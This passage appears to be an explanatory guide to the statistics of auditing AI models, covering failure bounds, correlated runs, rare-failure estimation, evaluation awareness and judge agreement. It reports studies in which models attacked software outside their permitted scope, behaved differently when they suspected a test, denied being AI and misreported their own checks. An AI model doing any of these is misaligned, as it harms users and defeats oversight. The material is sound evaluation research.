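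### What zero failures prove

Suppose an auditor collects 300 independent answers and finds no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, and she can calculate how high it might plausibly be. The chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, an approximation often called the rule of three.

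A 1% bound allows for up to 10,000 failures a day in a service used a million times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 3 million clean runs. The runs must also resemble actual use. If all 300 are repeats of one question, the bound applies only to that question.

The pharmacy chain's written claim sets a 2% limit on the failure rate, and a system at or above that limit may pass at most 5 audits in 100. Leaving aside scoring errors, the auditor needs 149 independent answers with no failures, 236 with at most one, or 313 with at most two. She has to choose one plan before she starts, because if she keeps adding questions until the count looks good, a bad system gets several chances to pass. Marsh's 2 failures in 200 would not have been enough, because they give an upper bound of about 3.1%, which is above the limit.

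The same calculation applies to a perfect record. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two of OpenAI's models on a simulated attack on a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 about once in 20 attempts. AISI had also misconfigured the test, giving the models more internal access than intended at the start, and more runs of the same setup would have repeated the mistake.

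### Why 1,000 runs can be worth 156

The calculations so far assume independent answers, but runs of the same question tend to produce similar answers. If an assistant gets a question about teaspoons wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. A tenth run of that question therefore adds little evidence about how well the assistant answers the other questions customers ask.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-item correlation, written ρ. At ρ = 0, every item has the same failure rate and each run is fresh evidence. At ρ = 1, each item either always fails or always passes, so one run of it is enough. For *k* items run *m* times each, the number of independent observations they are worth is

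*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If an audit runs each of 100 items ten times, and answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 1,000 / 6.4, or about 156. An auditor who treats the 1,000 answers as independent will report a margin of error that is too small by a factor of about 2.5.

| Items | Runs of each | Total answers | Worth, at a correlation of 0.6 |
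|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 166 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 items and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same item, going from 10 runs per item to 100 takes ten times as much computation and adds the equivalent of about ten independent observations. More runs cannot raise the total above the equivalent of 100/0.6, or about 167 independent observations.

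The correlation also raises the upper bound given by the zero-failure rule. A thousand clean answers would put the bound at 0.3% if they were independent, but if they are equivalent to only 156 independent answers, the bound is about 1.9%. An auditor who has seen no failures can't estimate the correlation from her own results, because every item has the same result. She can use a value from an earlier test of a similar system. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count items instead of runs, which gives a bound of about 3% for 100 items.

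The 0.6 is only an example. In Larsen's study, 72% to 82% of requests kept the same label in all 20 runs, so correlations for refusals may often be high. At temperature zero the correlation is close to 1, so repeats add almost nothing to an estimate of the average.

### When to buy runs and when to buy items

For a claim about average behaviour, an auditor should usually test new items rather than repeat tests on the same ones. Repeats are more useful when the claim concerns particular items, for example when the client wants a bound on the failure rate in each of 12 listed situations. The auditor also needs repeats to reproduce a disputed failure or to measure how much of the variation is due to chance.

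Cost matters too, because a good item may need a specialist to write and check it. If preparing an item costs *c* times as much as running and scoring it once, the most efficient number of runs per item is about

√(*c* × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

Suppose a pharmacist charges £20 to prepare an item and each run costs £1. With a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 3.7, so about four runs. A budget of £2,400 buys 100 items run four times each, equivalent to 143 independent observations. The same money would buy 80 items run ten times each, equivalent to 125, or 114 items run once, equivalent to 114. If the pharmacy already has thousands of suitable questions from customers, new items cost almost nothing, and one run of each is best. The auditor should still repeat a random subset to estimate the correlation.

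An auditor does not have to run every item equally often. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* introduces optstop, a tool that keeps sampling items whose results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. The paper reports that optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in a typical evaluation of 200 items with ten runs each.

That is a large saving, but the stopping rule has to suit the claim. An item can look settled after three refusals in a row, yet a model that fails 10% of the time on that item would still produce three refusals 73% of the time. The auditor must also average the answers within each item before combining items. If she runs the unstable items 20 times and the others three times, then pools all the answers, the unstable items will dominate the total and probably inflate the failure rate.

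### A frontier model in about 500 runs

AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release show how these calculations apply to a leading model. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises with a list of permitted targets. They measured how often it went beyond the list and attacked someone else's software without being asked. Another language model simulated the surroundings, so no real system was at risk. The team had switched off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

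The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, which implies about 500 runs per model. Astra took the most serious out-of-scope action in 29.2% of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The 500 runs are not independent, because each scenario appears five times. If they were, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 33% for Astra and 4% to 9% for Sol. In the worst case, where all five runs of a scenario give the same result, the 500 runs are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and the intervals widen to about 21% to 39% for Astra and 3% to 13% for Sol. Even these wider intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

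GPT-5.5 never took the action, but the team tested it on fewer scenarios. Fifty runs without the action, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%, close to Sol's.

Souly and colleagues also give some evidence that a frontier model can behave differently when the scenario stays the same. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early tests, Astra took the action in 26 of 50 runs. They ran each scenario five times, and 26 is not a multiple of five, so at least one scenario must have produced both outcomes. This does not replicate Larsen's study, because the model simulating the surroundings also varied from run to run.

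The team then added a sentence to those ten scenarios telling the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The count fell to 4 of 49. If the runs are treated as independent, the confidence intervals are roughly 39–65% without the sentence and 3–19% with it. Repeating the original wording, even thousands of times, would not have shown how much that sentence mattered.

The intervals also don't show how often Astra would do this for ordinary users, because the team designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour. Astra sometimes wrote that its surroundings looked simulated, which may have affected its behaviour. Some runs also reached their length limit before the model finished, so longer runs might have given higher rates.

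OpenAI compared the same two models in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, but both rankings could be right because the tests used different tasks and counted different behaviour.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures are too rare to find reliably by repeating a test. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, 500 runs have only a 5% chance of including one. Angell and colleagues estimate such rates with importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate for that change.

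They start by making an unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference while it is answering, which makes it more likely to comply. To keep its answers close to those the original could give, they can blend the two versions or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They sample answers from this altered model and have a judge mark the harmful ones. Each harmful answer then receives a weight:

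weight = (probability of the answer under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling in their experiments with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

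The method requires access to the model's internal activity and token probabilities, which an outside auditor of a commercial model rarely has. Its estimate can also be too low if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version almost never does. The paper's comparison used 10,000 ordinary runs per request, which is too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling gives the failure rate for one request at a time, but a developer may want to know what will happen across millions of different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of failure for each request in a test set and look at the highest values. They found that these values grow predictably with the number of requests, and used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times more requests than they had tested.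 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this method as better suited to anticipating when rare failures will appear than to measuring the probability of a particular failure.

Angell and colleagues combined the approaches by using their estimates for individual requests to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. Any such forecast has the same weakness as the pharmacy's September questions, because future requests may not resemble the test set.

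## Choosing the situations to test

Ortega found many of the assistant's failures by rephrasing questions after it refused, and Marsh could not have found those failures by repeating her own questions. Running each of her 200 questions 1,000 times would have measured their failure rates very precisely, but it would not have shown how the assistant responds to parents who word their questions differently.

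A situation is a request together with its context, such as who is asking and what came earlier in the conversation. A random sample of requests can miss a rare situation, just as repeated runs can miss a rare failure. A sample of 200 requests will miss a situation that makes up 1% of requests about 13% of the time, and one that makes up 0.1% about 82% of the time. Running the same 200 requests again doesn't change those chances. The auditor therefore needs a list of situations, or a population to draw them from.

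### Where to get situations

A random sample of real users' requests is the best support for a claim about average behaviour. But it covers only people who already use the service, and it may contain few examples of the failure that worries the client most.

Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues at AISI faced this problem in *RealityTest* (2026), which studied whether AI systems admit to being AI. They first asked 503 people in the UK about times when they couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. About 90% of those who had been unsure described commercial settings such as customer service, and few mentioned fraud or impersonation. The team then searched Reddit for discussions of scams, online dating and similar cases, and wrote test scenarios from both sources.

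Written scenarios can support a claim about each situation on the list, including rare and serious ones. They don't show how often each situation occurs, so an auditor who wants an average has to weight the results by each situation's share of real requests. Suppose the pharmacy's auditors test three situations equally often:

| Situation | Share of requests | Failure rate in the test | Contribution to the average |
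|---|---|---|---|
| Parent asks once, in millilitres | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Parent asks in teaspoons | 4% | 10% | 0.40% |
| Parent keeps rephrasing after a refusal | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |
| All requests | 100% | | 1.75% |

The weighted average of the three failure rates is 1.75%, just under the chain's 2% limit, while a plain average would be 17%. If persistent parents made up 2% of requests instead of 1%, and simple questions 94%, the weighted average would be 2.14%, over the limit, so the verdict can depend on a share of requests that nobody has measured.

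A language model can also rewrite each question in hundreds of ways at almost no cost. These variants help show that a result doesn't depend on one wording, but they may not cover the wordings people use. Gausen and colleagues turned queries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the average distance between pairs, where 0 means the same meaning. The distance was 0.53 for 100 machine-written queries and 0.85 for queries from people. A model is also likely to pass or fail variants of the same question together, so 100 variants provide much less information than 100 separate questions.

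An investigator who wants to find the worst case can do what Ortega did and pursue whatever seems to draw out failures. Language models can now do much of the searching. As with Ortega's 50 questions, the result supports a claim that a failure exists, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers would encounter one.

### How much the wording matters

Admitting to being an AI is a simple behaviour with a fairly clear right answer, and laws in the EU and California already require disclosure. Gausen and colleagues still found that models' answers depended heavily on how people asked.

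In one study, 784 people from 49 countries responded to scenarios such as text messages from a charity fundraiser whose replies arrive suspiciously fast. Each participant typed or said what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. This produced 3,152 queries in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked questions such as "Are you married?" or requested a video call, and many didn't probe at all.

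For the main comparison, the team kept only the direct questions because it thought a model should at least answer those honestly. It tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, and gave them no instructions about revealing that they were AI. The text models revealed it between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o revealed it 13% of the time, while its GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time.

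| Share of the variation in disclosure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 26% | 37% |
| Choice of model | 18% | 10% |

By a rough calculation from the text figures, a model that discloses half the time on questions of average difficulty would disclose about 83% of the time on questions one standard deviation easier, and about 17% of the time on questions one standard deviation harder. This assumes that chance accounts for the third of the variation that the team's factors did not explain.

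If two auditors each test a different model with a single question of their own, the difference between the questions will therefore usually affect the results more than the difference between the models. Giving both models the same question removes much of this problem, because a question that gets evasive answers from one model tends to get them from others too. But the ranking may still change with another question, since the team found that some models are more sensitive to wording than others. For example, model A might disclose 95% of the time when a user asks "Are you a bot?" and 35% when the user asks "Can I speak to a real person?", while model B discloses 70% and 60% of the time. Both average 65%, but model A ranks first on the first question and model B on the second.

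An auditor who ranks models should test them all on the same large sample of wordings and report how the results vary across that sample. Some parts of the ranking may be fairly stable. In one study, the four models tested in both text and speech kept the same order, and the user's language explained only 1–3% of the variation.

The instructions around the question affected disclosure even more than its wording did. Adding "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the six best performers cut their disclosure rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% with no role to below 5%. Twenty earlier turns of conversation raised disclosure in some scenarios and lowered it in others, even for the same model.

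These queries are more realistic than ones a researcher would invent, but they aren't a sample of real conversations. The participants were responding to imaginary scenarios and following the survey's instructions to find out whether they were talking to an AI. A customer who only half suspects they are talking to an AI may ask differently or not ask.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A model's answer can also depend on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this "user awareness" with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. They worked mainly with Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the account holder's email address in the model's context. They changed the address and a short note about the user's name and job while keeping the task the same.

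The study used 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the US public. Each identity was paired with the same items in four tasks. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving very hard exam questions, grade answers, and respond to requests that were close to harmful.

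The average effects were small. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known people in AI than with the general public. Its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests about as often for both groups.

Claude's behaviour shifted much more for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it gave substantive help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often. For Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry, Claude gave such help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and they think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

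The team chose two Claude models for the full test because they had shown some of the largest effects in a pilot. A narrower test covered 24 models from six families but used only two of the tasks and one famous user, Askell. Reported confidence in their own behaviour was lower for 22 of the 24 models when she appeared to be asking, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. The team also ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, another developer's model. The largest effect there came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Askell ranked 45th.

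An auditor who logs in with her work email may therefore be measuring how the model treats auditors rather than ordinary users. This can happen even if she isn't famous, since invented employees of AI organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction. If the model gives a recognised safety researcher more help with dangerous requests than it gives the public, her tests will overstate the risk from ordinary users, and if it gives her less help, they will understate it.

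This is probably a minor concern for Marsh and Ortega, because the pharmacy's website has no information about who they are. Zhong and colleagues also mostly measured responses to fixed prompts rather than performance on critical tasks, so their results don't show that failure rates on such tasks change by similar amounts. A sensible precaution is to record all the identity information the tool passes to the model and to rerun a random subset of items under identities that resemble real users.

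### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness would be a more general problem than user awareness, because it could affect every auditor's results. Researchers can check for it by asking the model whether it is being tested, looking for remarks about tests in its written reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

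Even these scores depend on the auditor's choices. In one experiment, all six models rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the source of the real conversations can affect a model's score. Questions that worked well for revealing one model's awareness of being tested worked less well on others. A more basic problem with asking is that a model may recognise a test only once the question has raised the possibility.

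Remarks in the model's reasoning avoid that flaw, but a model can recognise a test without writing about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of evaluations, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that Opus 4.6 rarely recognised tests.

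The Transluce study shows the same decline. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces and the possibility of a test in 7.7%. Zhong and colleagues found both rates below 3% in the latest GPT and Claude models, although these models still behaved differently for different users. Not every model fits this pattern, as Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63% of traces. Bharadwaj also summarises work by AISI and the research company Goodfire in which newer open models mentioned tests more often than older ones.

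A model's internal activity might reveal what its reasoning leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of six open models to tell evaluation prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different activity, but not that a model recognised any particular prompt as a test.

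To check that, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model that showed when it recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity with three families of methods, none of which worked reliably. The trained model is artificial and responds mainly to obvious exam questions. It printed the symbol for 99.7% of questions from one multiple-choice exam but for only 5% of prompts from a well-known set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues regard this model as an easy case, so the failure is discouraging for auditors who hope to detect subtler recognition.

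### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers have tried to find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing that awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes such an experiment with OpenAI. The model's covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers deleted thoughts about being in a test from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts.

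When Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a study of open reasoning models, similarly found that changing a model's internal test awareness changed its safety behaviour, though the effect differed between models.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about tests changed open reasoning models' answers little or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study in which compliance differed by more than 1% between observed and unobserved conditions in only 5 of 25 models.

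The results may differ partly because they come from different models and tasks, and partly because deleting a sentence about a test doesn't necessarily remove the model's recognition that it is being tested. Together they give good evidence that this awareness changes behaviour in some models, but they don't provide a correction that an auditor could apply to another model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured.

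An auditor can at least report how much the verdict depends on runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose a model fails in 5 of 500 runs, and in another 100 of those runs it passes but writes that it may be in a test. Its measured failure rate is 1%. If it would have failed in all 100 of those runs under real conditions, the rate would be 21%. A range of 1% to 21% is too wide to decide whether the model meets a 2% limit, and it doesn't account for runs in which the model recognised the test without writing so.

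Sometimes an evaluator is right to give no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Watching real use

Auditors can't rely on test environments alone, according to Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that they need to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was unconvinced by sampling random interactions for people to review, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

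Chiodo's proposal suits claims about how a released product behaves now, because the requests are real, occur at their real frequencies, and haven't been influenced by an auditor's wording or email address. Repeating a test that the model recognises as a test can't provide the same evidence.

Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare or new dangers. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one, and even if it does, a user may already have been harmed. An unreleased model has no real conversations to sample. Past conversations also wouldn't show what happens when a company gives the model a new tool.

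Real conversations can also look like tests. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained the Qwen model, it wrote about a possible evaluation in 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Some of those users were probably trying to break the chatbot they were talking to, so this wasn't an absurd interpretation. If a model treats the conversation as a possible test equally often in tests and in real use, that tendency doesn't make the test misleading.

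The two approaches work better together. The pharmacy chain could have its auditors test dangerous situations before launch, then score a random sample of real answers each month. If the assistant does worse in real use than in tests of the same kind of question, the auditors should doubt the tests for rarer questions too. Customers would have to accept that someone may read their questions about a sick child, and the chain would have to remove names and other identifying details before sharing the questions with the auditors.

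### Making tests more realistic

AISI has tried to build tests from records of real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks from logs of their own institute's work with Claude Code, and had another language model simulate the user and the results of the software tools. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated. The most successful model picked out the simulated one 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

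This worked for ordinary programming tasks. When the team used the same simulation to give models a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still judged those transcripts to be tests more often than they did real ones. Souly and colleagues attribute some of this awareness to the task itself, since a chance to sabotage research at a leading AI company is unusual however convincing the surroundings. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reaches a similar conclusion for the open models it tested, where awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

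Making scenarios realistic also takes time. Hobbhahn says that his group now takes much longer to build good evaluations because it has to persuade the model that the scenario is real, and even true details may not convince it. One scenario told an OpenAI model about its successor, but the model did not believe that anything called o4 or o5 existed, so the testers had to rewrite the setup. He also worries that every remedy could make a model's awareness of being tested less visible without reducing it. If an auditor revises a scenario until the model stops mentioning a test, the model may still suspect one.

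Auditors can also take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. OpenAI researchers proposed this method, which lets auditors test a model on real requests before its release. But the earlier replies still come from an older model. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages and could still detect the original model's influence on how test-like a conversation seemed. Outside auditors also need the company to give them the conversations, and the method can't test requests that nobody has made yet.

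### What no set of tests can rule out

Suppose an auditor tests the pharmacy's assistant in a billion situations and finds no failures. Someone could write a second program that gives the same answers in all of those situations, but recommends ten times the correct dose to any parent who mentions a particular date next March. The auditor couldn't tell from her results which of the two programs she had tested. The same is true for any finite number of situations.

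Random sampling lets her put an upper bound on how common failures are, but not rule them out. If she tested 3,000 independent situations drawn from customers' requests and found no failures, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 0.1% of such requests. Failures within that bound could all involve requests from one group of parents or from a single day. The bound also doesn't apply to requests from outside the population she sampled. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or that waits for some other trigger.

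Looking inside a model can sometimes answer questions that testing its behaviour can't. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks that respond to inputs identically but compute their answers differently. No number of input–output tests could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The team also confirmed 220 of 223 claims about which components language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters use for particular tasks. A model's recognition that it is being tested may be harder to identify, since Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably predict the § symbol from internal activity.

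A client who needs a guarantee may have to change the product so that there is less to test. The pharmacy chain could have parents choose the child's age and the medicine from a menu, and have ordinary software display the dose from a fixed table. With 12 ages and five medicines, Marsh could check all 60 combinations.

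## Scoring the answers when raters disagree

Free text leaves more room for disagreement than a fixed dose table, where nobody would dispute Marsh's count of errors. Marsh rejected four of the failures Ortega recorded among the same 200 answers, so the failure rate was 7% by his reading and 5% by hers.

Audits with thousands of answers often use language models as judges, and these judges disagree too. A judge may score the same answer differently each time, or two judges may apply the same rubric (the written scoring rules) with different strictness. People may also read the rubric differently, and then nobody can say what score the judges should have given. The auditor first has to measure how much her raters disagree, and the most obvious measure can mislead her.

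### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers that two raters label the same way. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 answers. Each flags 60 as unsafe, but they have only 30 flagged answers in common.

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Rater A: safe | 30 | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 answers, or 94%. But most of the answers are plainly safe, so two raters who each flagged 60 answers at random would also agree on most of them. Both would flag an answer 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time and both would pass it 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time, which gives an expected agreement of 88.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from that level towards perfect agreement:

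kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.47.

If each rater had flagged 500 answers and they had shared 470, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

Both raters in the first example would report a failure rate of 6%, so a reader who saw only their totals would think they agreed perfectly. The rate is 3% if the auditor counts only the answers that both raters flagged, and 9% if she counts every answer that at least one of them flagged.

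Kappa can also look low when raters almost never disagree. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four language models repeatedly judge texts written for human resources software. When the question was whether a headline began with an active verb, the repeated verdicts matched 99.80% of the time. Yet Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to three or more ratings, was only 0.523, because nearly all the verdicts were the same and chance could account for nearly all the agreement. Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996 for the same question. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters agree by chance only when they are uncertain.

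On the 1,000 answers above, AC1 would be 0.93, which is misleadingly high for two raters who share only half their flags. The low kappa is probably the more useful warning in a search for rare failures. The auditor can avoid most of the argument over which statistic to use by publishing all four counts, so that readers can calculate either one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

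alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

It is also 0.47 in the example. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5.

For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 0.6 means 40% of the variation comes from the raters or from chance. An auditor with a fixed pass mark needs the version that measures absolute agreement, which falls if one rater always scores two points higher than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order.

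| Statistic | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | With any labels, but always beside another statistic |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and categories such as safe and unsafe |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more ratings of each answer, in categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing labels, or ordered categories |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, such as 1 to 10 |

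### A judge that changes its mind

An auditor can measure how consistent a judge is by sending it the same answer many times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1. The study used 29 tasks in areas such as coding, ethics and writing, with two answers to each. Each judge scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale and, for each task, chose the better answer 50 times.

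About 45% of the variance in single scores was noise within a question, and the rest reflected differences between questions. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points on average with one judge and 0.36 with the other. If such a judge gives one answer an 8 and another a 9, the auditor has little reason to think the second is better.

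She can't assume that the 45% applies to her own audit. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges had little real variation to detect. If the quality of the answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would make up only about 8% of the variance. The study also covers just two older models from one company.

When the judges had to pick the better answer, an average of 13.6% of their choices differed from their own most common choice for that pair. Setting the temperature to zero cut this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The inconsistency was concentrated in about half of the questions, where the rate averaged 23.6%, compared with 2.9% in the others. As with runs of the tested model, the auditor can save money by repeating the judging mainly for answers where the judge's verdict changes.

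Averaging reduces this kind of noise. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for the mean of 16 scores is a quarter of that for a single score, or about 0.3 points here. But averaging does not remove the effect of the judge's instructions. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. The auditor should therefore keep the judge's exact instructions and model version constant, and publish both.

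A judge can also give the same verdict repeatedly without a sound basis for it. Shergadwala's four judges ran at temperature zero and gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time on average, but their stated reasons varied much more. When the question was whether a performance review kept within 200 words, the largest group of matching reasons covered only about 19% of the runs. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. At least one of those counts is wrong, and an auditor who looked only at the verdicts wouldn't notice the error.

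Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for every check that code can do. In the pharmacy audit, a judge could find the dose in the assistant's answer and a short program could compare it with the leaflet. The judge might still pick out the wrong number, but it would no longer make the comparison.

### Judges with different standards

Steady judges can still disagree with one another. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reach the correct answer to a science problem by a shortcut. For example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their product, a 32-digit number. It estimated the size of the primes, then tried numbers in that range until the product matched, skipping the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

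Three models audited the same 300 solutions for such shortcuts, using the same instructions.

| Auditing model or rule | Solutions flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% |
| At least two of the three | 29.5% |
| All three | 22.0% |

An auditor who used only GPT-5.2 would have reported almost twice as many shortcuts as one who used only Claude.

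Most of this looks like a difference in strictness. All three models flagged the same 22.0% of the solutions, which is about 85% of those flagged by Claude, the most lenient. GPT-5.2 seems to have flagged nearly everything Claude did, and many more solutions besides. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 flagged more when given stricter rules, so for their final panel they gave it an earlier version of the instructions than the other two models received.

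Gemini and Claude agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. This doesn't show that they were right and GPT-5.2 was wrong, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. When the team compared judges with human experts on a set of labelled solutions, the kappas were only 0.53 for Gemini and 0.52 for Claude. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

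A vote among judges removes some individual errors but not shared ones. Letting a model judge its own answers also creates a conflict of interest. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions but 41.9% of other models'. The team barred every model from judging its own work, though this slightly lowered the panel's agreement with the experts.

### When people read the rubric differently

Human labels are the usual check on a model judge, but people don't always agree on what they are labelling. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built and nine colleagues used for a month. Lita stored remarks about itself, often prompted by everyday things such as a washing machine or frozen dumplings. The researchers wanted to know how many of these remarks were redundant, meaning that they conveyed nothing about Lita that an earlier remark had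 not.

Two members of the team labelled 100 pairs of remarks separately, using identical wording. They agreed on 58 pairs, with a kappa of 0.02.

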